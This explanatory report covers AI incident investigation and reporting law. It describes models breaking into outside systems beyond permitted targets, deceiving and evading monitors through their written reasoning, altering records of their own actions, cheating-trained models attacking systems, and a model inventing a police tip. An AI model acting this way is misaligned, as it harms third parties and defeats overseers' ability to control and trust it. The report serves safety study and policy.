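On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment problems alongside the security failure. In the full reassessment on 9 September, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

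If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this with counterfactual replay. Researchers returned to a chosen point in the record, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times.

| Model | What researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; steps outside the test stayed at about 45% |
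| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was live on the public internet | The original plan fell to 0%, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to carry it out |
| Research model | Made the real company look fictional | Stopping fell from 5.5% of runs to 0% |
| Research model | Offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty | It ended the task in every run within four turns of losing its target |
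| Opus 4.7 | Added proof that the company was real | It still engaged the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | The rate fell to 23%, nearly all of it reading only |

Mythos 5 kept acting the same way even though the evidence it was shown changed what it wrote, which is hard to explain if a sincere mistake was driving its actions. It may still have considered a simulation more likely, since it mostly stopped when told the truth unambiguously. But it continued with a potentially harmful plan after acknowledging that the target might be real, which was reckless whether or not the mistake was sincere.

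Another comparison suggested bias. Researchers showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the system as real in only about 1% of its steps. The copies could recognise the evidence, so the surrounding record must have affected how the model interpreted it. The model's earlier actions seem to have contributed. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

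The replays also undermined the most encouraging finding from July. The research model had stopped by itself in one recorded run, which had looked like a trait of the newer model. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It usually identified the company as real but rarely questioned whether anyone had authorised the attack.

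Replay is limited because the model starts with a record that already contains its earlier actions, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and a third model grades many of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. It also used interpretability tools, which look for concepts in a model's internal activity. These found weak evidence of doubt that did not appear in Mythos 5's written output, but they can produce false explanations.

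The company is examining its own models, so it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR has broader access than OpenAI gave, including staff and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Measuring the tendency and looking for its origin

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that had no solution within the permitted targets. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Mythos 5.1 did so in 33% of runs and Opus 5 in 31%. For a proportion $p$ in $n$ runs, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

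$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

With $p=0.82$ and $n=150$, the interval runs from about 75% to 87%. The same method gives roughly 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1 and 24% to 39% for Opus 5. Both are clearly better than Mythos 5, but their intervals overlap too much to rank one above the other. Neither is clearly better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22%.

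The interval covers only chance variation between runs. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The 82% is therefore useful for comparing models, but it does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack a real system.

Anthropic looked for the origin of the bias in training and found no single cause, but one decision probably contributed. The company had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, and another version without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further with more of these exercises. On a scale from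 1 to 10 (most biased), that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. The experiment amounts to a counterfactual replay of training, although it added a broader set of exercises than the company had removed.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained a version of Opus on 80 flawed exercises that a model could pass by cheating. The resulting model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce such behaviour, though the experiment doesn't prove that such training caused the real incidents.

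### Why the blame does not divide into percentages

A manager may want to know how much the model and the network each contributed to an incident. Suppose Mythos 5 leaves its permitted targets as often as it did in the simulation, another model never does, and a sealed network stops a model from reaching anything outside it.

| Share of runs that harm an outside system | Network sealed | Network open by mistake |
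|---|---|---|
| Model that stays within its targets | 0% | 0% |
| Model that leaves them in 82% of runs | 0% | 82% |

Sealing the network prevents all the harm, and so does correcting the model, so by that measure each cause gets 100% of the blame, for a total of 200%. Splitting the blame evenly brings the total back to 100%, but each cause would still get 50% if the model left its targets in only 5% of runs. The percentages therefore don't show how urgently either cause needs attention.

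Separate entries in the hazard log avoid this problem, because each cause has its own controls and can combine with other factors to do harm. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. If the log had listed only an open network as the cause of the July incidents, controls based on it would not have prevented those actions. An open network would also remain a hazard with a better-behaved model, since the next model might behave worse.

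Anthropic's corrective actions fit three entries. The last column proposes a check for each.

| Log entry | Controls added | Evidence that they work |
|---|---|---|
| Test network is open by mistake | Verify isolation before every evaluation; have the model try to break out under supervision | A forbidden connection fails |
| Model leaves its permitted targets | State limits in the prompt; add alignment training; block the action and end the run | Lower rates in new simulated tests |
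| Task has become impossible | Confirm that each task can be solved; reward models for stopping | The model stops when its target disappears |

The impossible task needs its own entry because it contributed to incidents in which the models behaved quite differently. In a January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of another setup error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between those attempts it broke into an outside system.

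Prompts now have to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as facts about the network. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas a false statement of fact can encourage the model to treat real systems as simulated.

### Searching half a billion transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, but it missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while preparing records for METR. The missing runs included the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

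The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known cases is weak evidence that the search works. A method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and the people designing this search already knew what the four looked like. Claude also did not review the 472 million transcripts that the software passed over. If staff read a random 300,000 of those and found nothing, the rate would be below 1 in 100,000 by the rule of three, which could still leave about 4,700 incidents. Anthropic could learn more by planting varied, invented incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds.

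A model's written reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor flagged the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm in its reasoning. A developer should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

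All these searches depend on accurate records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence. But METR could include only incidents that someone had detected and reported, and OpenAI's agents later altered some records of their own actions.

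### Automating the search for a cause

Having a model find the decisive mistake could save people from reading long transcripts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), using failure records from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. They defined the decisive mistake as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best result for finding the exact step was 14.2%. Current models probably do better than the older ones they tested.

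One case at Anthropic in 2026 supports that expectation for software faults. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the code changes behind the reasoning bug, along with the related code, it found the fault, while Opus 4.6 did not. However, the engineers already knew which changes contained the bug.

Even a tool that scored perfectly on such a benchmark would miss some causes, because it can only choose among the steps in a transcript. The open network in the security tests was not a step that any agent took. The tool would instead point to the moment when Mythos 5 chose its plan, and an investigator might then overlook the setup. Automated attribution is more useful for suggesting which replays to run first than for deciding the cause.

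### A false tip and 72 days

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, this time on live websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the company asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page contained no description.

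According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Again there were two causes, a gap in the instructions and a model that made up testimony to complete a task. Anthropic could separate them by replaying the task on a copy of the page, once with forms forbidden and once with forms allowed but invented facts forbidden. A ban on forms alone would not stop the model from inventing testimony in an email.

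The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation, so the event was a near miss only by luck. The same disclosure describes models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

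Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. In an August account of its security work, Anthropic had admitted that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had finished. The company's search of 481 million transcripts, described on 9 September, either did not include this run, missed it, or ranked it below the four break-ins.

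Anthropic could still investigate after 72 days because it had kept the logs of its own tests. Records of customers' use may not last as long. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. It has agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping records longer wherever agents handle money, use people's accounts or do other work where incidents would be more likely or more serious. If a customer's agent had sent the same tip and nobody had noticed for 72 days, Anthropic would have deleted its copy of the evidence under a 30-day limit six weeks before the discovery.

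## How incident information reaches the maker of the underlying model

When a model fails inside a customer's product, its developer often sees neither the harm nor the records that would explain it, so the developer depends on other organisations to report the failure. The European Union has gone furthest in requiring such reports by law, but its requirements take effect at different times and don't cover one link in the reporting chain.

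### A wrong dose passes along the chain

Many people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. Suppose a hospital in the EU uses a product that drafts prescriptions from clinic letters. The product maker, a small company, built it on a general-purpose model rented through a cloud service. The model turns "15 mg weekly" into "15 mg daily", a doctor signs the prescription, and the patient spends a week in intensive care before recovering.

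Under the EU's AI Act, the hospital is the deployer and the product maker is the provider of the AI system. The company that developed the model has separate duties as a model provider. The table covers the case where the product counts as high-risk under the Act.

| Link | Duty | Deadline | Information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician to hospital | Hospital's own rules | Set locally | Letter, draft, signed prescription, time | Now |
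| Hospital to product maker | Article 26 | Immediately | The incident; logs stay available for six months or more | August 2028 |
| Product maker to authorities | Device law for harm to health; Article 73 for breaches of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days | Report, then investigation and correction | Device law now; Article 73 in effect from August 2028 |
| Product maker to model provider | None stated | Set by contract, if at all | Set by contract, if at all | – |
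| Model provider to the EU's AI Office | Article 55 and the Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health | Chain of events, cause, related near misses | August 2025 |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital that identifies a serious incident to tell the product maker (the provider) first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The hospital must also suspend use of the product if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours, and the provider's duties then pass to the deployer, in this case the hospital. The hospital could then file the report, but it could hardly investigate a model it cannot inspect.

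The European Commission's *Article 73* generally gives the product maker 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The product maker may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

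Article 73 would mostly not apply to the methotrexate case, because software that guides treatment is generally a medical device. For high-risk AI in devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and makers report harm to health to the device regulator. Device law also covers malfunctions that might have led to serious harm, so the product maker might still have had to report the error if a pharmacist had caught the daily dose in time. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, requires actual harm, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that the Act has no reporting duty for mere "incidents".

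The product maker must also look for problems before anyone complains. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that deployers "may" provide. The article does not itself oblige the hospital to send routine data, so the product maker should ask for it in the contract. There is no official template yet, but the Commission must adopt one by 2 September 2027.

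The law mainly covers information passing from the model provider to the product maker. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the two to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the model provider will give, but it does not require the product maker to tell the model provider about failures. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that Article 73 does not require companies in the chain to cooperate with an investigation either. The product maker can therefore demand help only as far as Article 25 and its contracts allow.

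Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a voluntary way to comply. Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release, for example through user feedback, reporting channels and privacy-preserving logs. Under Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents, model providers that sign the Code agree to check news reports and incident databases and to tell product makers how to contact them. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

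The model provider's duty to report serious incidents, the last in the chain, took effect first. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until those dates. In the meantime, the AI Act requires the model provider to report serious incidents but does not require the hospital or the product maker to tell anyone about them.

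The deadlines do not limit the total delay. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code's 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health starts when the model provider learns that its model was involved. Suppose the patient falls ill on 1 March and the product maker files its device report on time, but first mentions the case to the model provider at a routine meeting on 30 June. The model provider could then report on 15 July, 136 days after the patient fell ill, without anyone having missed a deadline.

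### Where the information stops

The product maker in the example rents the model through a cloud service, so it may have no contract with the model provider. Schnurr argues that each company should exchange information with its direct suppliers, which would then ask their own suppliers. This is more practical than expecting a small company to negotiate with every supplier, including some it cannot identify. However, reports would then pass through an additional company that can delay or drop them. Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of and had accepted such a use. A model provider could then avoid the Article 25 duties while hospitals used its model through products it did not know about. The think tank that published Schnurr's paper received support or input for the series it belongs to from companies including Microsoft, which sells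 access to models, although Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

A product maker with a contract may still not report an incident to the model's maker. The quickest fix for the methotrexate error is to add "Never change how often a patient takes a drug" to the prompt. If that works, the product maker has little reason to report the error and may prefer not to disclose it, but other products built on the same model still have the weakness.

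Losses at each link add up quickly. Suppose the weakness affects 30 products and causes 10 wrong doses a year in each, or 300 in all. If clinicians report 1 in 10, hospitals pass on half of those reports, and product makers pass on 1 in 5, the model provider can expect

$$300 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 3$$

reports a year. Each product maker can expect only half a report, and about 61% of them will hear nothing in a given year. The model provider is the only company in a position to notice that several products share the fault, but it hears of only 1 case in 100. If product makers forwarded everything they received, it would hear of 15 cases.

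Even when a report reaches the model provider, it may be hard to use. Hospitals and their suppliers often want the provider to store no patient data, and under a zero-retention agreement the provider has no copy of the failed request. The product maker may be unable to share the real letter for privacy reasons, but it could write a fictional letter that triggers the same error and send it with the prompt, the settings and the share of runs that fail.

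A product maker can also miss the cause of a rise in errors if the model changes but its name doesn't. Many providers offer both a dated version of a model and a general name that they redirect to newer versions. Suppose the product drafts 40,000 prescriptions in a quarter and the model behind the general name changes halfway through. If the error rate rises from 1 to 5 in 10,000, the product maker can expect 2 errors before the change and 10 after it. If it knows the date of the change, it can see that the split is suspicious, since chance alone would put 2 or fewer of 12 errors in the first half only about 2% of the time. Without the date, it has 12 errors and an average rate that matches neither version. Using a dated name solves most of this problem, although the serving software can still change, as it did in the Claude faults of 2025.

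Logs pose a similar problem. Schnurr notes that product makers using a model over the internet typically have no access to the model provider's logs. The hospital knows what happened to the patient, the product maker knows the prompt, and the model provider knows which server and software produced the response.

A model provider can't close these gaps by watching its own traffic more closely, because "15 mg daily" is an ordinary instruction for many drugs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Most of those incidents were faults the operator could in principle observe. The share reported by people would presumably be higher for injuries that happen days later on a hospital ward.

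Contracts could fix much of this before the high-risk rules apply. Schnurr suggests that suppliers announce changes and known problems without being asked, answer requests when an investigation needs more information, and warn product makers about serious incidents in other systems that use the same model. A contract should also add the missing duty for the product maker to report suspected model failures to the model provider, including those it has already fixed with a prompt, and should set a deadline and name a contact for these reports. If the model provider neglects its own duties under the Act, the product maker can complain to the Commission, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* explains.

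### A failure that did reach the model provider

In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In PIRG's tests, the bear explained where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics. OpenAI suspended the toy's maker, FoloToy, for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, reviewed its safeguards, and resumed sales before the end of the month.

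The information reached OpenAI because outsiders bought the toy, tested it and published the results. This is a good example of learning from a near miss, since nobody had to be hurt first. But OpenAI's known response dealt only with one customer, as its response to Replika had in 2020. Suspending a developer removes the immediate danger but doesn't show whether the model, FoloToy's prompt or a missing filter was at fault. It also gives other product makers a reason to stay quiet, since a company that reports its own failure could lose the model its product depends on. A model provider that wants such reports should promise not to cut off customers just for making them.

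### American rules and the events of 2026

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most powerful models, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition in a law that takes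 effect in 2027.

These laws are much narrower than the adverse event reporting system that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended to the state's governor. That system was meant to show what harms AI causes in practice, and the report pointed out that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems such reporting uncovered.

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. Nobody was physically injured, so only the fourth category could plausibly have applied. The agents had tried to fool what they believed was an examiner, and some had altered records of their actions, but it is debatable whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. When a reporting rule depends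 on that question, a developer can decide that it need not report.

OpenAI notified EU authorities. The Code gives a model provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns of its model's involvement. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence linking their agents to the attack, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. Even in the EU, it is not entirely clear whether the duty applies to an unreleased model. The European Commission's *Recital 115* calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, but Article 2 of the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

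No such rule applied in the Medicare case. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government was not told until September. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found no AI-specific reporting mandates outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. Data breach laws usually place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. A five-day reporting rule for the developer would have helped only once OpenAI recognised the breach.

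The US government began building a broader system in October, prompted by an incident that Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which was processed. After Anthropic disclosed this, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

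The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or safeguards, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An event does not count as a control incident if an attacker's hidden instructions were the primary cause. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting.

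The table applies these rules to three real events and the invented one. The entries are judgements based on the definitions, except for the outcomes already described for the Hugging Face breach.

| Event | California | EU duty of the model provider | US voluntary practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Below the threshold | OpenAI notified authorities | Control incident |
| Medicare portal breach | Probably below the threshold | Uncertain, since the harm was outside the EU | Probably a control incident |
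| Visa applications | Below the threshold | No serious harm | Control incident |
| Daily methotrexate | Not covered | Report once the provider knows | Not covered |

The federal practices would have caught all three real events if developers had followed them. They would miss the methotrexate error, because the model broke no safeguard and made a mistake in a customer's product. An American hospital would have to tell the device's manufacturer about the injury, but none of these rules would then require anyone to pass the report on to the model provider.

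### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief proposes changes to the EU and state regimes. The right-hand column pairs each with a problem from 2025 or 2026.

| Recommendation | Problem |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The AI Act and most of California's categories require harm |
| Include events in training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test |
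| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI set the scope of the outside review |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible | Volunteers found agents' posts that they could not link to a company |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Providers may delete customers' records within weeks, or never store them |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies fear that reports will be used against them |
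| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted tests before it knew that its repair worked |

Near-miss reporting would probably add the most information, because it would have covered the warnings in May and June as well as the breach. It could also produce far too many reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats any event that could have caused harm as a near miss, and an agent under test may produce several a day. If ten developers each reported 20 a week, a regulator would receive 10,400 a year. At one working day per report, that would take about 47 analysts. Regulators could accept a short form for most events and require a full report only when, for example, an agent reached an outside system or defeated a safeguard. The NRC screens its event reports in a similar way.

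Liability is the harder problem. As Hoefer points out, a candid report can help someone suing the company by revealing what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short. The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission helps a little, but a plaintiff could still try to use the facts in it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed in 2024 that the law should protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. That protection should cover the report and not the conduct it describes. A developer that ignored repeated warnings should not escape a lawsuit by reporting a later one, but reporting should not leave it worse off than a competitor that stayed silent. Nobody knows how many more reports a safe harbour would bring, so a pilot is a sensible way to test this.

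A useful report on a sandbox escape may explain how to repeat it, so developers should be able to send the details to an authority in confidence and publish the lesson once the flaw is fixed. Schnurr similarly suggests that suppliers share sensitive information through a regulator or a trusted third party. Preserving data also puts privacy at risk, particularly in medicine. One compromise would be to keep model versions, settings and timestamps for a long time, but delete patients' text after a short period unless someone reports a problem.

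None of the seven would make a product maker report to its model supplier, because they concern developers of frontier models. The methotrexate case needs an additional rule requiring product makers to report suspected model failures, including near misses, to the supplier. This would add little work if they could send the supplier a copy of the report they already prepare for the device regulator, without the patient's details.

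### What public databases can add to a hazard log

Until such reports exist, a product maker can learn from other people's failures in the AI Incident Database and a similar news-based collection, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A safety team could search them for wrong doses, confused units or altered prescriptions, and compare each case with its hazard log. One credible case is enough reason to add a missing cause or write a new test, even if it involves a different product. The team should record which details are confirmed, because journalists may blame "the AI" when the prompt or a person was responsible.

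The number of stories is much less useful. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count combines three things, which can be written as

$$N = q \times E \times r,$$

where $q$ is the share of harmful events that reach the database, $E$ is exposure and $r$ is the rate of harm per use. Suppose that stories about dosing errors triple in a year. If use of the products and the share of errors that journalists report both doubled, the rate of harm fell by a quarter, since 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3. The databases also favour events reported in English and contain too few slow or widely spread harms, so they could easily miss a prescribing error in a Portuguese hospital.

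Incident totals can be very unstable. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each. It found 12 for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Some entries described many cases at once, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, so the jump is weak evidence that chatbots became more dangerous. The underlying difficulty is that nobody has agreed whether one model's failure in many deployments is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues identify as an open problem.

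Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as an event and over what period. The product maker could ask, "Among weekly methotrexate prescriptions drafted with our product, how many are written as 'daily' each month?" It can answer from its own records and those of the hospitals that use the product. These records include the prescriptions where nothing went wrong, which no news database contains.

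The answer then places the hazard in one of four groups, according to whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling. If prescriptions double and errors rise by 50%, errors per prescription have fallen by 25% and the hazard counts as "mitigating". That label is useful for judging a repair, but 50% more patients are receiving the wrong dose, so the hazard log entry should stay open.
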